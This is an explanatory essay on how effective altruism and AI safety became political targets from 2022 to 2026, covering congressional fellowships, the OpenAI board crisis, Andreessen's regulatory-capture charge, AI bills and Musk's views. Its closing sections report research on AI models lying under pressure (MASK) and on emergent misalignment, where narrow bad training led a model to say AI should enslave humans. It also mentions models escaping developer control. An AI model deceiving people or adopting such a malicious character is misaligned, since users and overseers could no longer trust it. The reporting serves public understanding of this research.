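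Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows, and a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the agencies, so senators could have experts on their staff at no cost to their offices. Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, were leading the work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license advanced AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

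Open Philanthropy also paid for research that the fellows' bosses read. That spring it had given more than $15 million to RAND, a large policy institute, and since 2019 it had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had recently joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed contacts a licensing plan meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He said it had gone to about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

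The critics of the network whom Politico quoted came largely from AI ethics and government watchdogs. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, repeated the ethics scholars' complaint that the network distracted from present harms, and added that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called talk of cataclysm "speculative science fiction". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and his foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows' money came from.

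The people and organizations named responded to most of these criticisms. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk and did not assign them to particular offices. He would have preferred Congress to hire its own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower its staff. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation had no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and that its OpenAI grant was for safety research, not a purchase of shares. Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND and CSET said donors had no say over their findings, and Senate offices said senators made their own decisions.

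The reporting is strongest on disclosure. A programme document from August 2022 said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised ideological diversity, and the wording about shared interests later disappeared from the fellowship's web page. Alstott's request for secrecy also looks bad, although RAND explained that the plan was unfinished. The evidence that the funders wanted to enrich AI companies is weak. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", which would be an odd position if the company's allies were trying to arrange licensing for its benefit.

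In December 2023 the same outlet reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for another group of Senate AI fellows, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It also described RAND's part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. In February 2024 it reported that the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had begun to lobby Congress directly. The corporate funding suggests that effective altruists were using a common way to influence Congress rather than a new one. They were using it on a subject in which almost nobody else in Congress had expertise.

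### Five days in November

A month after the first Politico story, the movement's name appeared in business news around the world. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to see that AI benefited humanity. Investors, including Microsoft, had no vote, and a majority of directors could remove any of the others without warning. After three departures that year, six directors remained: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

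Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, and McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, but that was a business connection between two early Facebook employees. Sutskever had no known link to the movement.

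On Friday, November 17, these four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took charge, and Brockman resigned. On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return, while the directors talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies.

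Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch who had said AI might threaten human survival. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday, November 21, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

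### Was it an effective-altruist coup?

Because the directors would not explain their actions, others offered their own explanations. McCauley later testified to hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had invested in OpenAI, wrote that week that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI.

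There are real grounds for suspicion. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, which Sutskever thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. After the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replied that this outcome could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the proposed merger with Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about Toner's connections to Anthropic. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The board also discussed making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that this was worth considering "among our set of difficult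 options".

Sutskever started the revolt from outside the movement, which counts against the theory. Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and directors with ties to effective altruism held only two. Sutskever said he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with him. He wrote a 52-page memo, probably at D'Angelo's request, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Toner gave the same account of how the revolt began, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. At one point that autumn, Sutskever had also supported removing Toner from the board. The proposed merger with Anthropic came up only after Altman had gone. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic proposed it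 first, but he opposed it, and the talks ended almost at once.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary says the board acted within its discretion, but hurriedly and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings count against the view that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous AI system. However, the summary is short and was released by the company that had rehired him, and the full findings remain private. In Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION*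 (2024), Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). Murati, who had no tie to the movement either, testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who was right.

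Safety was one of the subjects on which the directors thought Altman had misled them. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. But Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never checked it, and he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether Altman had opposed the review. McCauley said the board doubted its own oversight just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Toner's and McCauley's beliefs about AI may have influenced their votes, since people who expect it to become extremely dangerous will care more than most about whether its maker tells them the truth. That influence would not amount to a plot. "Coup" fairly describes the secrecy and haste, and Sutskever blamed the rush on directors who lacked experience. But calling it an effective-altruist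 coup leaves out the roles of Sutskever, who wrote the memo, Murati, who supplied the evidence, and D'Angelo, who asked for it and kept his board seat.

### How the criticism reached Republicans

In 2023 the people who attacked effective altruism over AI were mostly journalists, ethics scholars and investors. They included Venkatasubramanian, who had worked for Biden, and Khosla, a Democratic donor. Lazzaro (2023) told business readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". When conservative outlets picked up the Politico story, the Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing", a word Politico had not used, and The New American emphasized the claim that companies were stoking fear for profit.

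Republican officials were slower to link AI safety with effective altruism. Their attacks on Bankman-Fried in 2022 were mainly about his gifts to Democrats. Rounds and Young employed Horizon fellows, and Senator Josh Hawley had joined Blumenthal in proposing the licences that critics called an effective-altruist scheme. After Alstott testified in September 2023, the Republican senator Mitt Romney said the evidence had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". That December the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee objected to the Commerce Department's plan to fund AI safety research at RAND. Their complaints, that the process was opaque and that the field's research too often cited itself, were about the work more than about effective altruism.

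In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz requested a foreign-agent investigation of a British research group. By 2025 the conservative press was connecting the fellows to disputes inside Trump's coalition. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* observed that effective altruists and national-security hawks both wanted to keep advanced chips from China. By September 2026, as Forlini reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was denouncing effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the movement's opponents online were circulating some members' support for open borders, which neither Raji nor Khosla had mentioned in their complaints.

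## 2023: the word "doomer" and the charge of regulatory capture

Investors and engineers who wanted AI built quickly called anyone who wanted it slowed a "doomer." In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen extended the word to people who feared killer machines, hate speech or job losses from AI. He also accused AI companies of exploiting these fears to get the government to protect them from competitors.

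### Doomers and decels

"Doomer" is older than the argument over AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil used it for members who expected fuel shortages to bring down industrial society. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan applied it to a cartoon of a hollow-eyed young man in a black knit cap who has given up on the future. Climate activists used it for people who said it was too late to stop global warming.

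The word "doomer" fit some of the people who warned of an AI catastrophe. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would probably fail to make AI safe in time and should aim to die with dignity. Researchers were asking one another, half as a joke, for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe. But most of the people opponents called doomers thought they could prevent a disaster and were trying to. Paul Christiano had spent years developing methods to keep AI under human control, and the label covered him as well as Yudkowsky.

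Accelerationists, who think faster AI development is good and slowing it is the greater danger, used the word "doomer" most eagerly. In 2022 a few of them, posting under pseudonyms on Twitter, began to call their position effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a parody of effective altruism. In December 2023 Forbes identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The group borrowed from thermodynamics and the philosopher Nick Land, and argued that nobody is wise enough to steer the growth of markets and intelligence, so attempts to steer it end in central control.

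They called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, with an echo of "incel". The term at least describes what someone wants to do rather than their presumed mood, but it applies equally to a person who wants a permanent ban and one who wants an annual audit.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which published his 7,000-word essay on June 6, 2023. A week earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

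In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last.

Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI a category error, arguing that software is mathematics that people own and control, and has no more wishes than a toaster. But the danger that concerns catastrophic-risk researchers doesn't depend on AI having wishes. A chess program has none and will still take a careless player's queen, and the researchers worry about far more capable systems pursuing a badly chosen target in the same way. Andreessen's other objection, that nobody had said what evidence would disprove the danger, was fairer in 2023, when the field had few agreed tests.

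His argument about harmful output is the one that joins AI safety to content moderation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who feared killer machines called their field AI safety. People who fear hate speech and misinformation have partly taken it over, under the name AI alignment.
2. To align AI with human values, someone must decide whose values count.
3. The people deciding belong to a narrow coastal elite, which also supports trust and safety on social media.
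4. Rules against the worst posts always spread to ordinary opinion, because agencies and activists ask for more as soon as a system for removing posts exists.
5. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so limits on its output will matter more than limits on posts.
6. Anyone who rejects this elite's morality should therefore resist alignment as they would resist censorship.

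The first premise gets the history backwards, since catastrophic-risk researchers used the word "alignment" first. Andreessen was right, though, that companies were using alignment methods to make chatbots inoffensive, which Christiano had complained about six months earlier. The second premise is sound, and critics on the left had asked the same question. The third describes a social class more than a movement, since ethics researchers and catastrophic-risk researchers seldom worked together and often disliked each other.

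As a director of Facebook's parent company, Andreessen had seen firsthand what the fourth premise describes, and the White House's pressure over vaccine posts gives it some support. But he is wrong to call the slippery slope "an inevitability". Twitter had dropped its rules on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022, and YouTube stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election four days before his essay appeared.

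Even if all five premises were true, they would justify having many developers with different policies, not leaving models untrained. Andreessen himself accepts limits on child pornography and incitement to violence. The premises also don't count against work on preventing catastrophe, because the question of whose values to apply is easy to answer for instructions for starting a plague, even though it is hard for jokes.

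Andreessen discusses plagues under the fifth fear. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He points out that bioweapons are already illegal. Enforcing the law works fairly well against bank fraud, because the police may recover the money. It works less well against an epidemic, because prosecution cannot reverse the harm and the person who caused it may not expect to survive. Andreessen and the catastrophic-risk camp therefore agree that people could misuse AI to cause mass death, but disagree about the remedy.

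He attributes his opponents' persistence to their motives. He suggests that some scientists exaggerate the danger to make themselves seem more important, that some researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that others belong to an apocalyptic cult whose donors had included Sam Bankman-Fried. As proof of extremism he cites a call for air strikes on data centres. The call came from a magazine article in which Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke it. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that Yudkowsky was hardly a typical critic of AI.

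### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In October, Andreessen (2023) widened the attack in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He said a "mass demoralization campaign" had opposed technology and life for six decades under a dozen names, including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He was thus treating catastrophic-risk work, content moderation and AI ethics as the same enemy.

In June he had accused AI alignment of policing speech, but now he linked all three fields by accusing them of hostility to growth, and traced many of their ideas to Communism. He offered no evidence that they shared staff, money or plans, and the charge of hostility to growth fits some of the accused badly. Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the idea of existential risk, had published a paper in 2003 on how much humanity loses by delaying new technology.

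The manifesto's strongest argument is against delay. Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Suppose AI could eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then cause six million deaths. But with eight billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.075 of a percentage point. If the risk is zero, as Andreessen believes, delay saves no one from extinction, but the manifesto adds nothing to the June essay's case that it is zero.

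Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case about the risks of slowing down if he had left out his list of enemies. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* connected him with the accelerationists, a link he made openly by putting Beff Jezos first on his list of "patron saints".

Andreessen wrote that techno-optimists could be left-wing or right-wing. He had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and did not endorse Trump until July 2024. Neither essay attacks effective altruism by name. But the manifesto's list also included "sustainability" and "ESG", the practice of judging companies on environmental and social grounds. Republican officials were already fighting ESG, so a conservative who had never heard of existential risk would have found it on the list among familiar opponents.

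### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the regulation that covers them so that it protects them from competitors. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of the argument in 1971, writing that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major carrier to start up since it was created in 1938.

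Stigler's explanation rests on who has a reason to pay attention. If a rule takes $1 billion from 330 million consumers and gives it to ten companies, each consumer loses about $3 and will never notice. Each company gains $100 million, so it will hire lobbyists.

Companies still need a respectable argument. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, observed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong and made the moral case for the laws. Bootleggers quietly supported them because they made money when the legal shops were shut.

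Andreessen moved the example to Prohibition and applied it to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and from open models, which anyone can download and modify. He adds that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms of 2010, after which the largest banks grew.

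Andreessen then counts researchers who receive salaries or grants to study AI's dangers as probable bootleggers too. Jacobs followed one of the links he offered as proof and found a Stanford project that had reported benefits as well as risks. By the same test, Andreessen is a bootlegger, because his firm invests in AI and would gain from a lack of regulation. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, noted that the firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that market collapsed. But both sides' accounts oversimplify his interests, because the firm had reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that spring and so stood to gain from the supposed cartel as well.

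### Altman asks for a licence

The suspicion of AI executives had a solid basis. On May 16, 2023, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licensed AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, and audits by outside experts. OpenAI then had the best-known chatbot in the world, and Altman's proposal would have let the government decide who else could build one.

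Licensing favours large firms because much of its cost is fixed. If lawyers, tests and audits cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of that revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends half. Something similar happened after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, when websites cut back on outside technology suppliers and Google's share of the remaining business grew.

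Some safety rules may also be harder for developers of open models to meet. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can do none of this with other people's copies. A duty to shut down every copy, or to answer for every modified version, might be easy for OpenAI to meet but make open release impossible. Safety advocates reply that the same facts make open models more dangerous, since users can train away the safeguards and no one can recall published weights. Both points are true, and a rule can be justified by the danger and still help OpenAI.

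Altman did ask the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects from regulation. Opponents answered that a threshold would protect startups only temporarily, because those that succeed would eventually cross it.

The leading companies disagreed about licensing, which weakens the charge that it was their plot. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, supported licences for the most capable models. Google preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, and IBM's witness at Altman's hearing opposed creating a new one. A month after the hearing, Jack Clark of Anthropic came out against licensing. Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous".

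### Which companies supported which bills

If Andreessen's theory is right, leading companies should support AI regulation, especially rules that are costly for newcomers, and resist exemptions for small firms. This prediction can be tested against later bills.

| Bill | Main duties | Company positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Safety plans, a means of shutting models down, liability for catastrophes | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic obtained changes that weakened it, then gave cautious support. Elon Musk, owner of xAI, supported it. |
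| SB 53, California (law, 2025) | Published safety protocols, reports of serious incidents | Anthropic supported it. OpenAI asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead. Technology trade groups opposed it. |
| RAISE Act, New York (law, 2025) | Safety protocols, reports of serious incidents | Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early version. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the narrower final one. |
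| FRONTIER Act, Congress (introduced July 2026) | Outside audits, risk plans and incident reports, varying with the developer's size | Anthropic circulated its own draft, with weaker rules on auditors and on blocking models. |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill, Senate (under negotiation in autumn 2026) | Measures against the risks of advanced AI | Disagreements with Anthropic held it up. |

The prediction failed on SB 1047, the strictest of the state bills, which most of the leading developers fought. Anthropic asked for changes before giving the guarded approval described in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest developers without doing much to keep out small ones. The large developers' opposition fits ordinary self-interest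 and is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were behind the push for regulation.

AI companies were more receptive to bills that required less of them. SB 53 requires the biggest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*, which describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to support it. Anthropic and several rivals already published such protocols. A law that makes a company's existing practice mandatory for everyone adds little to that company's burden, which is a milder form of the regulatory capture Stigler described. But SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it places little burden on startups.

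Anthropic itself used the startup argument in New York. In June 2025 Clark complained that the RAISE Act's key definitions were too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. A sponsor replied that he had written the bill to exclude such companies. Governor Kathy Hochul later narrowed the bill to resemble California's law and cut the fines.

The companies have most consistently wanted a single national rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that the industry was asking for one federal transparency standard in place of several state ones. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules even as it endorsed SB 53. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to override state laws unless a "rigorous" federal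 law replaced them, and to require independent testing of the most powerful models.

Congress moved slowly. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors split it off from a broader bill. Scott Franklin, the Republican co-sponsor, said it would cover only the "handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

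In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on an AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who thought it was the only such bill with a chance of passing before 2027. In October, Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. That would be regulatory capture if Anthropic was trying to weaken the bill, but the opposite if it was insisting on stronger terms.

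### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes when the bill would let the government block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend the model.

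Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The company they were checking could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no licence and would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI pointed out that they would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted, not the harm of leaving the model in use. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state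 legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set its own standards. However, Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language, did not contain everything the company wanted, and took its damage thresholds from California law. He said the power to halt a model was substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse, but not with a standard so strict that officials could never use it. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety,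 answered that the government needs to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes in this field are permanent.

The draft fits Stigler's account better than Andreessen's. A company had written rules for its own industry that would have protected it from state legislatures and hostile officials, but would not have done much to protect it from startups. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, which a would-be cartel would be unlikely to do, since expensive, licensed audits are a good way to keep newcomers out. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after the executive branch had singled it out. The safety advocates, the "Baptists" in Andreessen's analogy, publicly attacked the company, which was supposed to be their "bootlegger" ally.

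### Did companies invent the risk?

Andreessen claimed that AI companies gain from some kinds of regulation and that they made up the danger to get such regulation. The companies do gain, above all from weak national rules that replace stricter state ones. People on both sides often treat evidence for one claim as if it settled the other.

Yandle's theory does not support the second claim. It explains who lobbies for a law, and we can't learn from that whether drink does harm. In 1977 Congress wrote rules that in effect made new coal power plants install equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned clean coal. The sulphur was bad for people's lungs even though producers of dirty coal had lobbied for the rules, alongside environmentalists, to avoid losing customers to cleaner mines.

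OpenAI and Anthropic also did not invent the fear of AI, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about dangerous machine intelligence long before either company existed. Altman called machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

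Critics of the companies make a better version of the charge, that executives amplified a fear they had not created. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and it shifts attention from complaints about present models to future ones. AI ethics scholars had been saying this before Andreessen, and he agreed with them to the extent that he told readers to watch what the executives did rather than what they said. Altman's record gives the critics some support. He called for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead, but had turned against prior approval by 2025, when it had more rivals.

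Safety advocates answer that this is a reason for legislators to write strict rules without the companies' help, and that people no longer have to take anyone's word for the danger. By October 2026, Hashim could cite a summer of "rogue AI incidents", the kind of evidence Andreessen had said was missing. The fear inside the companies also seemed sincere. Gold quoted a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September as saying that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

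## 2023–2026: Elon Musk on extinction risk and "woke AI"

Elon Musk hated the filters on chatbots, which Marc Andreessen also rejected, but unlike Andreessen he feared killer machines. In 2014 he said that people developing AI were "summoning the demon". He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute the next year, then helped found OpenAI, partly because he did not trust Google with the technology. He left OpenAI's board in 2018. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he had just bought Twitter, and conservatives would soon celebrate him for opening its files on moderation.

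That December Sam Altman complained online that users were coaxing ChatGPT into racist and sexist answers and then taking offence. Fortune quotes Musk's reply: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". Musk saw training a model toward the wrong politics as the danger itself, while Paul Christiano, who complained about inoffensive chatbots in the same month, feared a backlash against alignment research.

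His friend David Sacks soon connected this complaint to the older one about social media. Sacks said OpenAI's "safety layer" was biased, and told anyone who had disliked Twitter's trust and safety staff to "wait until the AI does it". Musk commented on a clip of these remarks, according to *Elon Musk Allegedly Forming New AI Venture To Take On ‘Woke’ ChatGPT*.

### The pause letter, TruthGPT and xAI

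Musk registered his own AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the pause letter of March 2023 came out with his signature. Critics suspected that he wanted time to catch up. The dates support them, but he had been giving the same warning for nine years, and a pause would have helped him catch up only if other companies observed it. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that Musk said that June he had not expected anyone to agree.

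In April he made both complaints on Tucker Carlson's Fox News programme. Fortune reported that he warned that AI endangers humanity, called for regulation and complained that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct". He promised a rival, TruthGPT, that would seek the truth above all. He thought this "might be the best path to safety", because an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, an interesting part of it (gHacks, *Elon Musk's latest project*). *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'* (Zahn, 2023) also quotes him as saying that training AI to be deceptive is a path to "AI dystopia".

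In July, Musk announced xAI, a company built to fight "woke AI". AI experts had earlier told TIME that the idea was "ludicrous". *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described xAI's purpose as building a superintelligent AI to save humanity from extinction. Musk later told a closed meeting of senators that AI could do great good but might also destroy civilization (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*). xAI's chatbot, Grok, followed in November.

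Musk continued to support regulation after he moved to the right. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, and six weeks later he called SB 1047, the California bill that Andreessen's firm was fighting, a "tough call" but said the state should probably pass it. His support for the bill surprised many people, but Dan Hendrycks had already said that Musk "is definitely pro-regulation", according to *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* (Albergotti 2024). Hendrycks advised xAI and ran the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI but refused the rest, which it said would harm innovation. This is good evidence that Musk distinguished rules against catastrophe from other rules.

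Musk later sounded less worried, or at least more resigned. He said AI would "most likely" be good, and that he would like to be around to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). By July 2026 he wanted rival laboratories to review one another's frontier models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

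### Does political training make AI dangerous?

Musk gave his fullest version of the argument in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison. He said some developers make their models politically correct, by which he meant making them say things they don't believe or giving them contradictory beliefs. He argued that such a model has learned to deceive and may "go insane and do terrible things". Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence within five or six years. On his argument, political training is an extinction risk because a deceptive machine that intelligent could kill everyone.

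Developers do give chatbots political habits, but many of those habits aren't lies. The Washington Times (2023) recalled a viral example in which ChatGPT refused to say a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation. The refusal was a foolish moral judgment rather than a false statement of fact. Google's image generator fits Musk's charge of lying better, because in February 2024 it drew black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943.

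A model may also repeat a falsehood because it learned it from its training data. Deception requires the model to represent the truth and output something else. In 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK to test for this. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again in a setting that rewarded a false answer, and counted how often the model contradicted itself. Leading models often did, regardless of their political leaning.

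Experiments have made it much more plausible than it seemed in 2022 that training an AI model to behave badly on one subject can make it behave badly on others. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. When they asked it a selected set of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Other researchers got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, and a team at OpenAI got it with wrong answers about health, law and car repair. The usual explanation for this effect, called emergent misalignment, is that the model learns what sort of character would give such answers and then answers as that character whatever the subject.

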